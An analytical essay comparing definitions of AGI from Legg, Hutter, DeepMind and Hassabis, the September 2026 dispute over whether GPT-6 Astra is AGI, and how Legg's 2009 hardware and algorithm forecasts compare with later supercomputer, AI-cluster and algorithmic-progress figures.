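$\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. $E$ contains every such environment that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in $E$.

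Suppose, for illustration, that a game of pressing two buttons alternately takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 100. The button game then has a weight of about one in a thousand, while the weight of chess has 30 zeros after the decimal point. A program that plays perfect chess but cannot learn to alternate two buttons will score very badly. Legg and Hutter make this point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

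The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor but welcomes the general approach. The scores also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure length, a problem that Legg and Hutter acknowledged but could not fully solve.

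Even someone who accepts the formula can't use it to date the arrival of human-level AI. It puts all agents on one continuous scale, from an agent that acts at random up to the theoretical ideal, AIXI, with no point marked "human". Nobody knows where a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that the score might be surprisingly low, since the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already do better. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. By 2011 Legg was at DeepMind and trying to approximate the measure. Legg and Veness (2011) admitted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

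So the formula could not define "roughly human level". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the Legg–Hutter score as its theoretical measure, but treats the exact threshold as unimportant and uses "AGI" to mean a system of roughly median human intelligence.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg described a more usable threshold in December 2025, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He sets the threshold for minimal AGI at what people can typically do, because a system below that level still fails at things we expect almost anyone to do. A much higher threshold would exclude many people, even though we normally consider people generally intelligent.

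Full AGI covers everything that human minds can do, including extraordinary things such as inventing a new theory in physics or writing a great symphony. Legg distinguishes it from AI that matches ordinary human thinking, because a developer could build the latter without knowing how to reach the level of an Einstein or a Mozart. Artificial superintelligence would be as general as AGI but far more capable than any human. Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence properly, but every definition has had some significant problem.

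Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known. It has to match that performance on every task, because Legg cares about generality and a single failure shows that the system lacks an ordinary human ability. If it passes, a team of people has a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may look inside the system and try whatever they like. If they find no such task, Legg would accept that minimal AGI has arrived for most practical purposes.

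The second stage is the better half of this proposal, because developers can train a system for a fixed set of tasks but can't prepare it for whatever a determined opponent will think of next month. The test still requires someone to judge what people "typically" do. A team that finds the system hopeless at cryptic crosswords, for example, will have to argue about whether that counts.

Legg expects full AGI "three, four, five, six years later" than minimal AGI, and probably within a decade of the interview. Counting from 2028, the year by which he gives minimal AGI a 50% chance, that means about 2031 to 2034. When Fry asked about his old prediction of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, the two agreed in the interview that it meant minimal AGI, and Legg added that people could find it on his blog from 2009.

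They will find the date there, but no distinction between minimal and full AGI. Still, it is reasonable for Legg to read his forecast as being about minimal AGI, because "roughly human level" sounds more like an ordinary person than like Einstein. He also expected sceptics to deny its arrival and things to get "really crazy" only some time later, so he can't have thought of it as the top of the scale. However, he drew the distinction long after making the forecast, and applying the forecast to the easier of the two made it more likely to come true on time.

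### DeepMind's levels and its ten faculties

DeepMind had already published its own scale, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023, which sorts systems by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its table. Level 0 is no AI. A level 1 system is somewhat better than an unskilled human, level 3 starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and level 4 at the 99th, and a level 5 system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, are at level 4, but only as narrow systems.

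*From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" to mean Level 2 of the 2023 scale, "Competent AGI", which it equates with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. This is close to Legg's minimal AGI, but a minimal AGI must not fail at any typical task, whereas a competent one only has to manage most of them. A system with one serious gap could therefore count as Competent AGI without meeting Legg's definition.

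In March 2026 DeepMind followed the levels with a proposal for measuring progress. Legg is one of its authors. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning

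The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system tasks it has never seen, and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They could then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten numbers, one for each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. None of these profiles is labeled "AGI", though the second looks a lot like minimal AGI.

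If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median in all of them. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the true share must be larger, but it would still be well under half. A machine that only just reached the median in all ten would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

The framework is much less useful for full AGI. Burnell and colleagues point out that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability, and a sample without someone like Einstein can't show whether a system matches that level of ability. They also don't include creativity as a separate faculty, because it is difficult to measure objectively.

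Most of the necessary tests did not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and did not think existing benchmarks could reliably evaluate a system's cognitive abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google was opening a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, to fill the gaps. When Hassabis said in an interview released three weeks later that DeepMind was "pretty much on track", he may have been right, but by his company's own account nobody had a good way to measure that progress.

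### Hassabis's bar and the Einstein test

Hassabis's standard is all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His favourite test is to train an AI system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's breakthroughs, and see whether it could make the breakthrough itself. Almost every person would fail that test, so he evidently means what the human species can do, not what a typical person can.

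Reports differ on the cutoff year. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quoted him as giving the system knowledge up to 1911 and asking it to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala gave the same dates in October. Another version has a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal, which Einstein published in 1905. Both pairs of dates make sense, so he has probably used both examples.

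A 1911 cutoff would give a system a larger head start than a 1901 cutoff, though. With a 1901 cutoff, the system would start with the experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and some partial explanations for that failure. With a 1911 cutoff, it would also have special relativity and several years of Einstein's work on gravity, including his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. It would still have to discover that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which took Einstein until 1915.

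Either version has problems as a practical test. Existing models have read about relativity many times, so somebody would have to train a new one on old documents. There are far fewer of these than a modern model normally learns from, so the system might fail simply because it had too little text. The examiners would also know the answer and could easily nudge the system towards it without meaning to.

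A pass would be strong evidence of scientific creativity. According to The Asia Business Daily, Hassabis went further and said, "If that is possible, that would be AGI". That doesn't follow by his own definition, because a machine might rediscover relativity and still be unable to read a diagram or learn a new job. In the same remarks, he complained that current systems lack consistent ability across all domains. The test is better understood as a check for the hardest part of AGI.

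Hassabis's standard for AGI is therefore much closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. This affects the claim that DeepMind is on track, because Legg attaches his 2009 forecast to minimal AGI, while Hassabis cites it in support of a date for something considerably harder. Hassabis's date of 2030 is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI but earlier than his range for full AGI. Either Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg about full AGI, or he has applied Legg's forecast of minimal AGI to a different event.

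### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system in late 2026 can prove new theorems as well as a research mathematician but can't keep learning after its training ends. It can use the information it is given during a task, but after a month of office work it has retained nothing from earlier tasks.

| Definition | Verdict | Date the verdict bears on |
|---|---|---|
| "Roughly human level" (Legg, 2009) | Unclear | 2025 (mode) and 2028 (mean) |
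| Universal intelligence (2007) | A score, but no threshold | None |
| Competent AGI (2023 levels) | Could pass | None directly |
| Ten faculties (2026) | Very uneven profile | Legg's 2028, as evidence |
| Minimal AGI (Legg, 2025) | Fails | Legg's 2028 |
| Full AGI (Legg, 2025) | Fails | Legg's 2031 to 2034 |
| All human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | Fails | Hassabis's 2030, since brought forward |

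The system is not a minimal AGI because it can't learn over time. Legg specifically mentioned this ability to Fry, saying that nobody expects new employees to know everything when they arrive, but they do have to learn. Burnell and colleagues also want systems to retain new knowledge and skills, and note that many current ones learn only during training or within a single context. The theorems don't make up for this, because Legg doesn't let a strength in one area offset a weakness in another.

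Other definitions do allow that. *A Definition of AGI*, which comes from outside DeepMind, compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and adds up the results, giving 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. It identifies long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in current systems. If the ten domains count equally, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, but calling it "nearly AGI" would overlook an ability that every office worker has.

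The imaginary system also shows a weakness in Legg's timetable. It is not a full AGI, but it already has one of the rare abilities that separate full AGI from minimal AGI, and it gained that ability before one that most people find easy. Legg knows that progress is uneven, and told Fry that AI might reach professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics before minimal AGI arrives. *From AGI to ASI* also predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. If many of the exceptional abilities come early, fewer will remain to be built once the ordinary ones are complete, and the gap between minimal and full AGI could be much shorter than three to six years. The gap could still be that long if the last exceptional ability is something like the originality that Hassabis wants to test.

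People who agreed about everything this system can and can't do could still disagree by several years about when AGI arrived. Legg says that when he asks people why their dates are so different from his, he often finds that some of them expect the same things to happen but define AGI differently.

### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether the model met the definition of AGI. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

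Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a blunter claim. He wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He had already announced AGI's arrival in March, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. AGI can't have first arrived both in March and with Astra in September. TechSpot (2026) thought he sounded both times as if he was trying to sell chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

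Legg told the *Financial Times* in mid-September, when he was launching the DeepMind Institute, that it was too early to declare AGI, according to 凤凰网. He accepted that companies define the term differently, but he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's definition, which 凤凰网 gives as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He thought the latest models could do some impressive things but were not yet at that level. The introduction that he, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika published on the DeepMind Institute site begins "As we near AGI", which also implies that it has not arrived.

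This is an odd position for someone who predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the arrival of human-level AI "when it does" happen. One can argue that this prediction has come true and that Legg is one of the sceptics. Astra came out about three months before the median of his original curve, so on this view his forecast was almost perfect, though he won't take credit for it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues more generally that AGI is here and critics keep raising the standard. Its example is Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI based on an educated adult, then turned to a list of ten requirements, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence.

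On the other reading, Legg denies that AGI has arrived because it hasn't. The existence of sceptics isn't proof either way. It's hard to accuse Legg of moving the goalposts, because nine months before Astra came out he had described minimal AGI and named continual learning and visual reasoning as still missing. If Voss remembers correctly, the people who popularised the term were already requiring "any cognitive task", done "reliably", in the early 2000s. Legg also objected to Astra using OpenAI's definition, not his own.

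Legg's judgement also has weaknesses. Failing one ordinary task would be enough to rule out minimal AGI, but the report of his interview gives no example of one that Astra fails. He gave his opinion about two weeks after the release, before anyone could have finished the adversarial test he recommends. He also works for a competitor of OpenAI, which gives him a motive to play down Astra, although as a forecaster he had a good reason to do the opposite.

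Some experts think neither side can prove its case. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that there is no single test for AGI and probably never will be, given how general it is supposed to be. Rebecca Johnson, whom the magazine also interviewed, did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to support the claim. That is a good objection to Brockman and Huang, who had the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short of AGI.

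The second reading is stronger, since Legg's criteria are older than the system and the people who declared that AGI had arrived offered hardly any. But the first remains possible, because the 2009 post's phrase "roughly human level" is loose enough to include a system with a few glaring weaknesses. Legg expects the argument to fade. He told Fry that within some years AI systems will be so generally capable that people will call them AGI and worry less about whether the word is correct.

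## How Legg reached his date, and how his assumptions turned out

Hassabis told Stebbings that DeepMind's founders reached their date by extrapolating progress in compute and algorithms. In December 2009 Legg published a plot of the speed of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years, with the trend extended to 2030. He had no similar trend for algorithms and relied instead on what he had been learning about the brain and on a guess.

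Legg expected supercomputers to reach about $10^{18}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030. Hardware would therefore stop being the obstacle, and the main question would be whether anybody could find the right algorithms. He took the brain as proof that a working design exists. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how it does reinforcement learning (learning from reward). They understood much less about the cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, language and planning, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could take its place.

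### The Halloween scenario

Legg had given a more alarming version of this argument a few weeks earlier, in his London talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College. Wood chaired the meeting and wrote up the last slide, which Legg had titled "the Halloween Scenario". Legg assumed that by the early 2020s, desktop computers with a petaflop of computing power ($10^{15}$ FLOPS) would be widely available. Researchers would have powerful algorithms along the lines of deep belief networks, a type of layered neural network then popular in machine learning, and would understand fairly well how reinforcement learning works in the brain.

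Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Those with promising results would get access to the supercomputers of the day, which would run at an exaflop ($10^{18}$ FLOPS). An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop would then have a thousand times more computing power, and machine superintelligence might appear without warning. Nobody would have a practical theory of how to build "Friendly AI", which stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

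This scenario was bold given what the algorithms could do. One of Legg's examples was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of the theoretical ideal agent AIXI. Wood reports that it could learn noughts and crosses, small mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man without anyone programming the right strategy into it, and that its developers were moving on to draughts.

Legg was right about the theory of safe AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), written well after Legg's deadline, Jared Kaplan still gave "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason not to let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Legg's prediction wasn't difficult, though, because very few people were working on the problem in 2009.

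The sudden thousandfold jump has not happened. AI companies built their own clusters and trained larger and larger models, so they saw weaker versions of most abilities before stronger ones. They also learned to predict part of the result. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, can be used to forecast how strong the model will be. Legg's scenario required researchers to first find an almost human-level algorithm on small machines, but the algorithms they found are unimpressive on small machines.

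### Supercomputers and AI clusters

Legg's graph showed scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer solving a very large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list uses it to rank supercomputers twice a year. The table compares his hardware predictions with the results, both in the arithmetic he used and in the less precise arithmetic common in AI.

| Legg's prediction | Result in the arithmetic he used | Result in lower precision |
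|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at $10^{18}$ FLOPS by 2020 | 2022 | 2020 |
| Supercomputer at $10^{20}$ FLOPS before 2030 | $2.2\times10^{18}$ by November 2026 | 2024 |
| Desktop at $10^{15}$ FLOPS by the early 2020s | About $1.7\times10^{14}$ in late 2022 | Late 2022 |

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass $10^{18}$ floating-point operations per second (one exaflops) in 2022. At the end of 2020 the record was about 0.44 exaflops, held by Japan's Fugaku, so Legg's date was two years early and the speed he predicted was a little more than twice the actual record. That is very good for a forecast made eleven years ahead, when the fastest computer was more than 500 times slower than his target.

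His second number has held up much less well. The record is 2.198 exaflops, set in June 2026 by LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that kept first place in November with the same score, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 1/45 of $10^{20}$ flops. The record grew by about 65% a year between late 2009 and late 2020, but it has only doubled since Frontier's debut, a rate of about 17% a year. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach $10^{20}$ flops around 2050. Legg had allowed for things to "slow down a bit" after 2020, but growth has slowed much more than that.

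Part of the reason is that spending has shifted to AI data centres. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the lowest turnover in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. The TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners run the benchmark and submit a score, and the companies with the largest AI clusters mostly don't.

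Those clusters are enormous by Legg's standards. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic used to train neural networks. By 2024, companies had clusters of 100,000 H100s, which can do about $10^{20}$ operations a second in total. GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. AI training typically reaches about 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed, so that cluster would run at around $10^{20}$ operations a second in practice.

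These figures don't belong on Legg's graph, however, because LINPACK requires double precision. This means using 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, while 16-bit numbers have only two or three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process many more of them at once. The H100 does about 67 trillion double-precision operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Climate simulations need the extra digits because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks work without most of them because training already consists of many small, noisy corrections.

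The published figures also mix measured speeds with theoretical ones. LineShine's score is its measured speed on the benchmark, about 80% of its theoretical peak according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). But people usually calculate an AI cluster's speed by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the chip's data sheet.

A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, does most of its calculations in lower precision and then corrects the answer, which gives a sense of how much precision affects measured speed. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, reached 1.809 exaflops on the ordinary test in November 2025, according to its manufacturer, HPE (2025). Its HPL-MxP score that year was above 16 exaflops. The date in the table is 2020, when Fugaku passed one exaflop on an earlier version of HPL-MxP.

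The lower-precision figures suit Legg's purposes better, because he wanted to know whether computers would be fast enough for AGI, and the extra digits make little difference to the AI systems people build. So it is fair to say that the world had the hardware he expected, and had it years early. This happened because companies decided to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI clusters and chip designers gave up precision to gain speed, not because of the trend he relied on. Anyone using his graph alone would have expected the slowdown after 2020 to delay AI, but spending on AI partly caused that slowdown.

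AI hardware capacity has also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November estimate that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Legg was right about which type of chip would matter. He wrote in 2009 that graphics cards could train deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. A commenter objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be heading in the wrong direction. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. Cutting the frequency by a factor of ten therefore allows 100 times as many cores to run on the same energy and do ten times as much work, provided the problem splits into many small pieces. He added that graphics chips were moving toward this design, which is closer to the brain's, since neurons fire hundreds of times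 a second while processors tick billions of times. Three years later, a team in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom.

### The petaflop desktop

The petaflop desktop did worst of the Halloween assumptions, though Wood had considered it the safest, "a fairly modest extrapolation of current trends". Legg's starting point in December 2009 was a PC with two high-end graphics cards, which could do about $10^{13}$ operations a second in single precision (32 bits). A petaflop desktop would have to be 100 times as fast. Two of Nvidia's best gaming cards from late 2022 reach about $1.7\times10^{14}$, which is only 17 times as fast.

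The same two cards pass a petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, and in October 2025 Nvidia began selling a small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, that it advertises as having a petaflop in 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so this is far from what anyone meant by a petaflop in 2009. The shortfall made little difference to AI research, because anybody with a credit card could rent an H100 by the hour. Legg's forecast depended on many groups being able to afford a petaflop, and they could by renting one.

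### A substitute for the cortex

Legg was less sure about algorithms. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack", and did not expect the neuroscientists studying it to help AGI researchers much for at least five years. He hoped machine learning would find a solution independently, and guessed that some time in the next ten years, work on several kinds of model would lead to "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex within an AGI.

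A generative model learns to produce data like the data it was trained on. "Temporal" means that it deals with sequences, and "hierarchical" means that it builds abstract features out of simpler ones. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, fits this description quite well. A language model built on it learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, using many layers, and the later layers tend to represent more abstract features. Legg had listed deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation and slow feature analysis as promising directions. He ended the list with "etc.", but none of the methods he named was the transformer. He correctly predicted what the model would do but was wrong about the mechanism, which is probably as much as one can expect from a ten-year forecast in machine learning.

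It is harder to say that these models had filled the role of the cortex by the end of 2019. GPT-2, the best-known language model then, wrote fluent paragraphs but soon lost coherence. Even now the comparison is incomplete, because a language model stops learning when its training ends, while a person's cortex keeps learning. On the 20VC podcast (transcript, *Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis said he was confident that large "foundation models" would be part of AGI, and that the only real question was whether they would be a key component or the whole system. He gave a 50/50 chance that further breakthroughs were needed.

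If language models turn out to be one component of human-level AI, Legg's 2009 sketch will look even better, because he never thought a generative model would be enough. His design also needed a reinforcement learning system. Today's developers do something loosely similar when they pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

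Kaplan published figures that suggest how much the later stage can add. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. The tests behind the index were not all run in the same way, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

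### What neuroscience contributed

Legg's confidence about reinforcement learning came from talking to experts. He asked leading researchers whether they would understand it in the human brain within ten years, and they said they already had "a pretty good idea how it works". He was then working under Peter Dayan, who had helped show that dopamine cells behave much as temporal-difference learning predicts. In that method, a learner keeps adjusting its expectations of reward by comparing each one with the next.

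That discovery is a strange reason to expect help from neuroscience, though, because AI researchers already had the algorithm. Computer scientists had developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' work on animals, and neuroscientists recognised it in the brain later. Legg still thought the confirmation was useful. Many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he took the brain's use of it as a good hint that they were wrong.

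A commenter who had read a fair number of neuroscience papers told Legg that nothing in them looked distinctly relevant to AGI and that there seemed to be no timeline for when things would become clearer. Legg replied that as hints from neuroscience accumulate, the space of possible designs known to contain a working one "contracts exponentially". If each hint ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand, but the original number is so large that astronomically many would remain. Legg also didn't know how many designs there were to begin with or how often new hints would turn up, so his reply is a good reason to study the brain but doesn't answer the point about the timeline.

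Legg expected neuroscientists to work out within a year or so which of three types of temporal-difference learning the brain uses, but they still argue about what dopamine signals represent. The transformer owes very little to neuroscience, since its inventors were trying to improve machine translation. DeepMind did borrow from the brain for its early Atari-playing program, which learned partly by replaying stored experiences, much as the hippocampus seems to do during rest. In April 2026 Hassabis was still looking to the brain for ideas. He suggested that AI systems might need something like the "consolidation" that happens in sleep, when the brain replays the day's memories and integrates some of them with existing knowledge.

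Neuroscience seems to have helped Legg and Hassabis more by giving them confidence that AGI was possible than by helping them build it. That confidence mattered a lot in 2010, when few people would fund the attempt, but it doesn't help determine whether the right year was 2025 or 2045.

### From a trend to a date

A forecaster can use a graph of computer speed to predict when machines will reach a given speed. To get a date for AGI from it, the forecaster also needs to know what speed AGI requires and to have grounds for thinking that the algorithms will be ready by then.

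Legg did not state a required speed in the December post. He compared $10^{20}$ to the approximate number of neurons in all human brains combined and of grains of sand on all the world's beaches, but those comparisons only show how big the number is. The Halloween scenario comes closer to stating one, with almost human-level algorithms running on a petaflop and superintelligence on an exaflop.

Readers questioned this at the time. Under Wood's account, a commenter called Richie suggested that human-level AI might need 10,000 exaflop machines, or $10^{22}$ FLOPS, because so much about intelligence was still unknown. Under Legg's own post, another reader wondered whether the brain solves some problems through the physical behaviour of its proteins, so that imitating it might take "a few more orders of magnitude" of computing power. Legg answered that quantum effects could not survive in a warm,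 wet brain. That was a good argument against quantum computing in the brain, but the reader had suggested proteins as an alternative to quantum computing.

The date depends heavily on the size of the threshold. While supercomputers were speeding up by 65% a year, a tenfold increase took about four and a half years. An error of a factor of 1,000, well within the range of disagreement among Legg's readers, would have moved the date by almost 14 years.

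A low threshold causes a different problem. Kurzweil, whose book had persuaded Legg in the first place, put the brain at about $2\times10^{16}$ calculations a second. Legg mentioned in the post that IBM was building a 20-petaflop supercomputer, which is the same speed, and it arrived in 2012. If matching the brain's speed were enough, the hardware for AGI would have existed 13 years before Legg's most likely date. Something other than hardware had to account for those years, and Legg evidently agreed, since he concluded that algorithms were now the main question.

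His date therefore depended on algorithms, and for those he had only a guess that a substitute for the cortex would appear within ten years. A substitute by 2019 and several years to combine it with everything else would give roughly 2025, but Legg did not set out his reasoning this way. He also wrote that he had held the 2025 date for ten years, and that he had learned far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before. If he acquired most of his arguments after choosing the date, they can't have led him to it, though they may have been good reasons to keep it.

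The reasoning Legg recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast includes a threshold, the point at which a model can train on more than a human lifetime's data. For text, developers passed that point at about the beginning of the decade. A person hears perhaps a few hundred million words by the age of 20, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020, on some 300 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Human eyes and ears take in much more than words, so the comparison for all data is less clear. Progress sped up at about this stage, as Legg had expected. But the threshold marks only the beginning of a period of fast progress, and nobody can work out from it how long that period will last before AGI arrives.

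### Is compute the obstacle or not?

In 2009 Legg concluded that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in making AGI possible. Hassabis, who is supposed to have shared Legg's forecast and the reasoning behind it, gave a surprisingly different view in April 2026. When Stebbings asked him about the biggest bottlenecks, he answered, "I think compute is the big one".

They were partly answering different questions. Legg was asking whether AGI was possible at all with the hardware of the coming decades, while Hassabis was asking what was holding DeepMind back that year. Hassabis also said he needed compute for more than training larger models. "The cloud is our workbench, basically," he told Stebbings. Researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may not work when DeepMind puts it into the main system. A laboratory with many researchers and ideas needs a lot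 of compute for this. Legg had said something similar in 2009, when he called computer power a tool "with which to hunt for the right algorithms".

The history of the transformer supports both men. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, estimates that training the larger of its two models took $2.3\times10^{19}$ operations. The PC that Legg described in 2009, at $10^{13}$ operations a second, could have done that in about four weeks if it had run at full speed and had enough memory. So hardware capable of training a transformer existed eight years before the transformer was invented, as Legg argued. Training GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, which is about a thousand years of work for the same PC. Someone could have invented the transformer on a good PC in 2009, but could not have trained one large enough to find out what it could do.

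Algorithms often help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older network it replaced for language. In a training run of about $10^{15}$ operations, the transformer was about as good as an LSTM with six times as much compute. The factor rose to 28 at $10^{17}$ operations, and the researchers extrapolated it to about 91 at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large one four times more efficient. A researcher who had only enough compute for the small run might well drop the idea. Because researchers often need more compute to tell which algorithms are worth having, compute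 and algorithms are not the separate trends that Legg's argument assumed.

AI companies already use a good part of their compute for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the remark that they are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publicly disclose how they allocate their compute, as one of three measurements of how fast the field is moving.

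Hassabis's other reason for wanting compute fits less well with Legg's conclusion. He said that larger models trained with more compute are more intelligent, and that the returns are still substantial, though smaller than at the beginning. In the 2009 post, Legg wrote that extra compute helps with the search and makes up for inefficient algorithms. He did not suggest that one algorithm would keep improving for years as developers gave it more compute, which is what happened with the transformer. On this point he underestimated how much hardware would matter.

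The speeds he predicted were also less adequate for training large models than they sounded. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations, about the largest amount in public estimates for 2024, would take an exaflop machine more than three years even at full speed. A machine with $10^{20}$ FLOPS would take 12 days. An AI company that had only the supercomputers on the TOP500 list would be very short of compute.

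Some researchers think the emphasis is now moving back to ideas. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 onward as another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right, the view Legg held in 2009 fits the years before and after 2020 to 2025, when most of the industry bet on scaling.

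### How fast algorithms improve

Legg published no rate of algorithmic progress in 2009, so there is no prediction to compare with today's estimates. The estimates are still useful because they indicate how much of the recent progress would continue if hardware growth slowed.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes, one year later, to train a model that is just as capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded, put the figure at about sixfold a year. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ like this:

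$$C=k\log F+b$$

Here $k$ is how much a model gains from extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated $k$ from families of Meta's Llama models trained with the same method and data at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. To get one year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or roughly 6.

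The uncertainty is very large, with plausible values across the three Llama families ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The central estimates are fivefold for the first family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, their answer would be close to the three earlier estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which range from slightly under threefold to about fourfold a year.

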